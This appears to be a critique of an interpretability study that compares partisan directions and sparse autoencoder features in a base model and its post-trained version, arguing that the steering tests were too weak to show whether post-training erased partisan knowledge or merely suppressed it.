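Tam used tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text, then ran 84 prompts through a base model and its post-trained version. The standard deviation of the prompts' positions along this direction fell from 0.235 to 0.07 after post-training. Five sparse autoencoder features for partisan arguments, such as attacks on Joe Biden, were occasionally active in the base model but were zero for every prompt in the post-trained one. When Tam added two of these features to the activations, the base model wrote partisan text,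 while the post-trained model kept giving balanced descriptions.

Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output. In earlier work, adding the whole partisan direction did change the post-trained model's stance, so at least one connection remains. The single features also pushed activations much less along that direction. At the same nominal strength, the anti-Biden feature moved them only about an eighth as far as the whole direction did (1.46 against 12). The post-trained model might respond to a stronger push, especially if a push has to pass a threshold before it affects the output.

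The examples also provide limited evidence that the features worked in the base model. With the progressive feature added, the model described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege", but it had generated the same words without steering. The clearest change came after Tam added the anti-Biden feature, when the model described diversity programmes as "a joke".

These results concern what the model advocates more than what it knows. The post-trained model can still list arguments for and against abortion access, so its balanced answers don't show that it has lost the partisan arguments. To tell whether post-training erased knowledge or suppressed it, researchers would need to ask both versions factual questions about each party's positions and add the features at several strengths. If the post-trained model answered correctly but didn't write partisan text at any strength, post-training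 would have disabled one route from the features to the output without erasing the knowledge.
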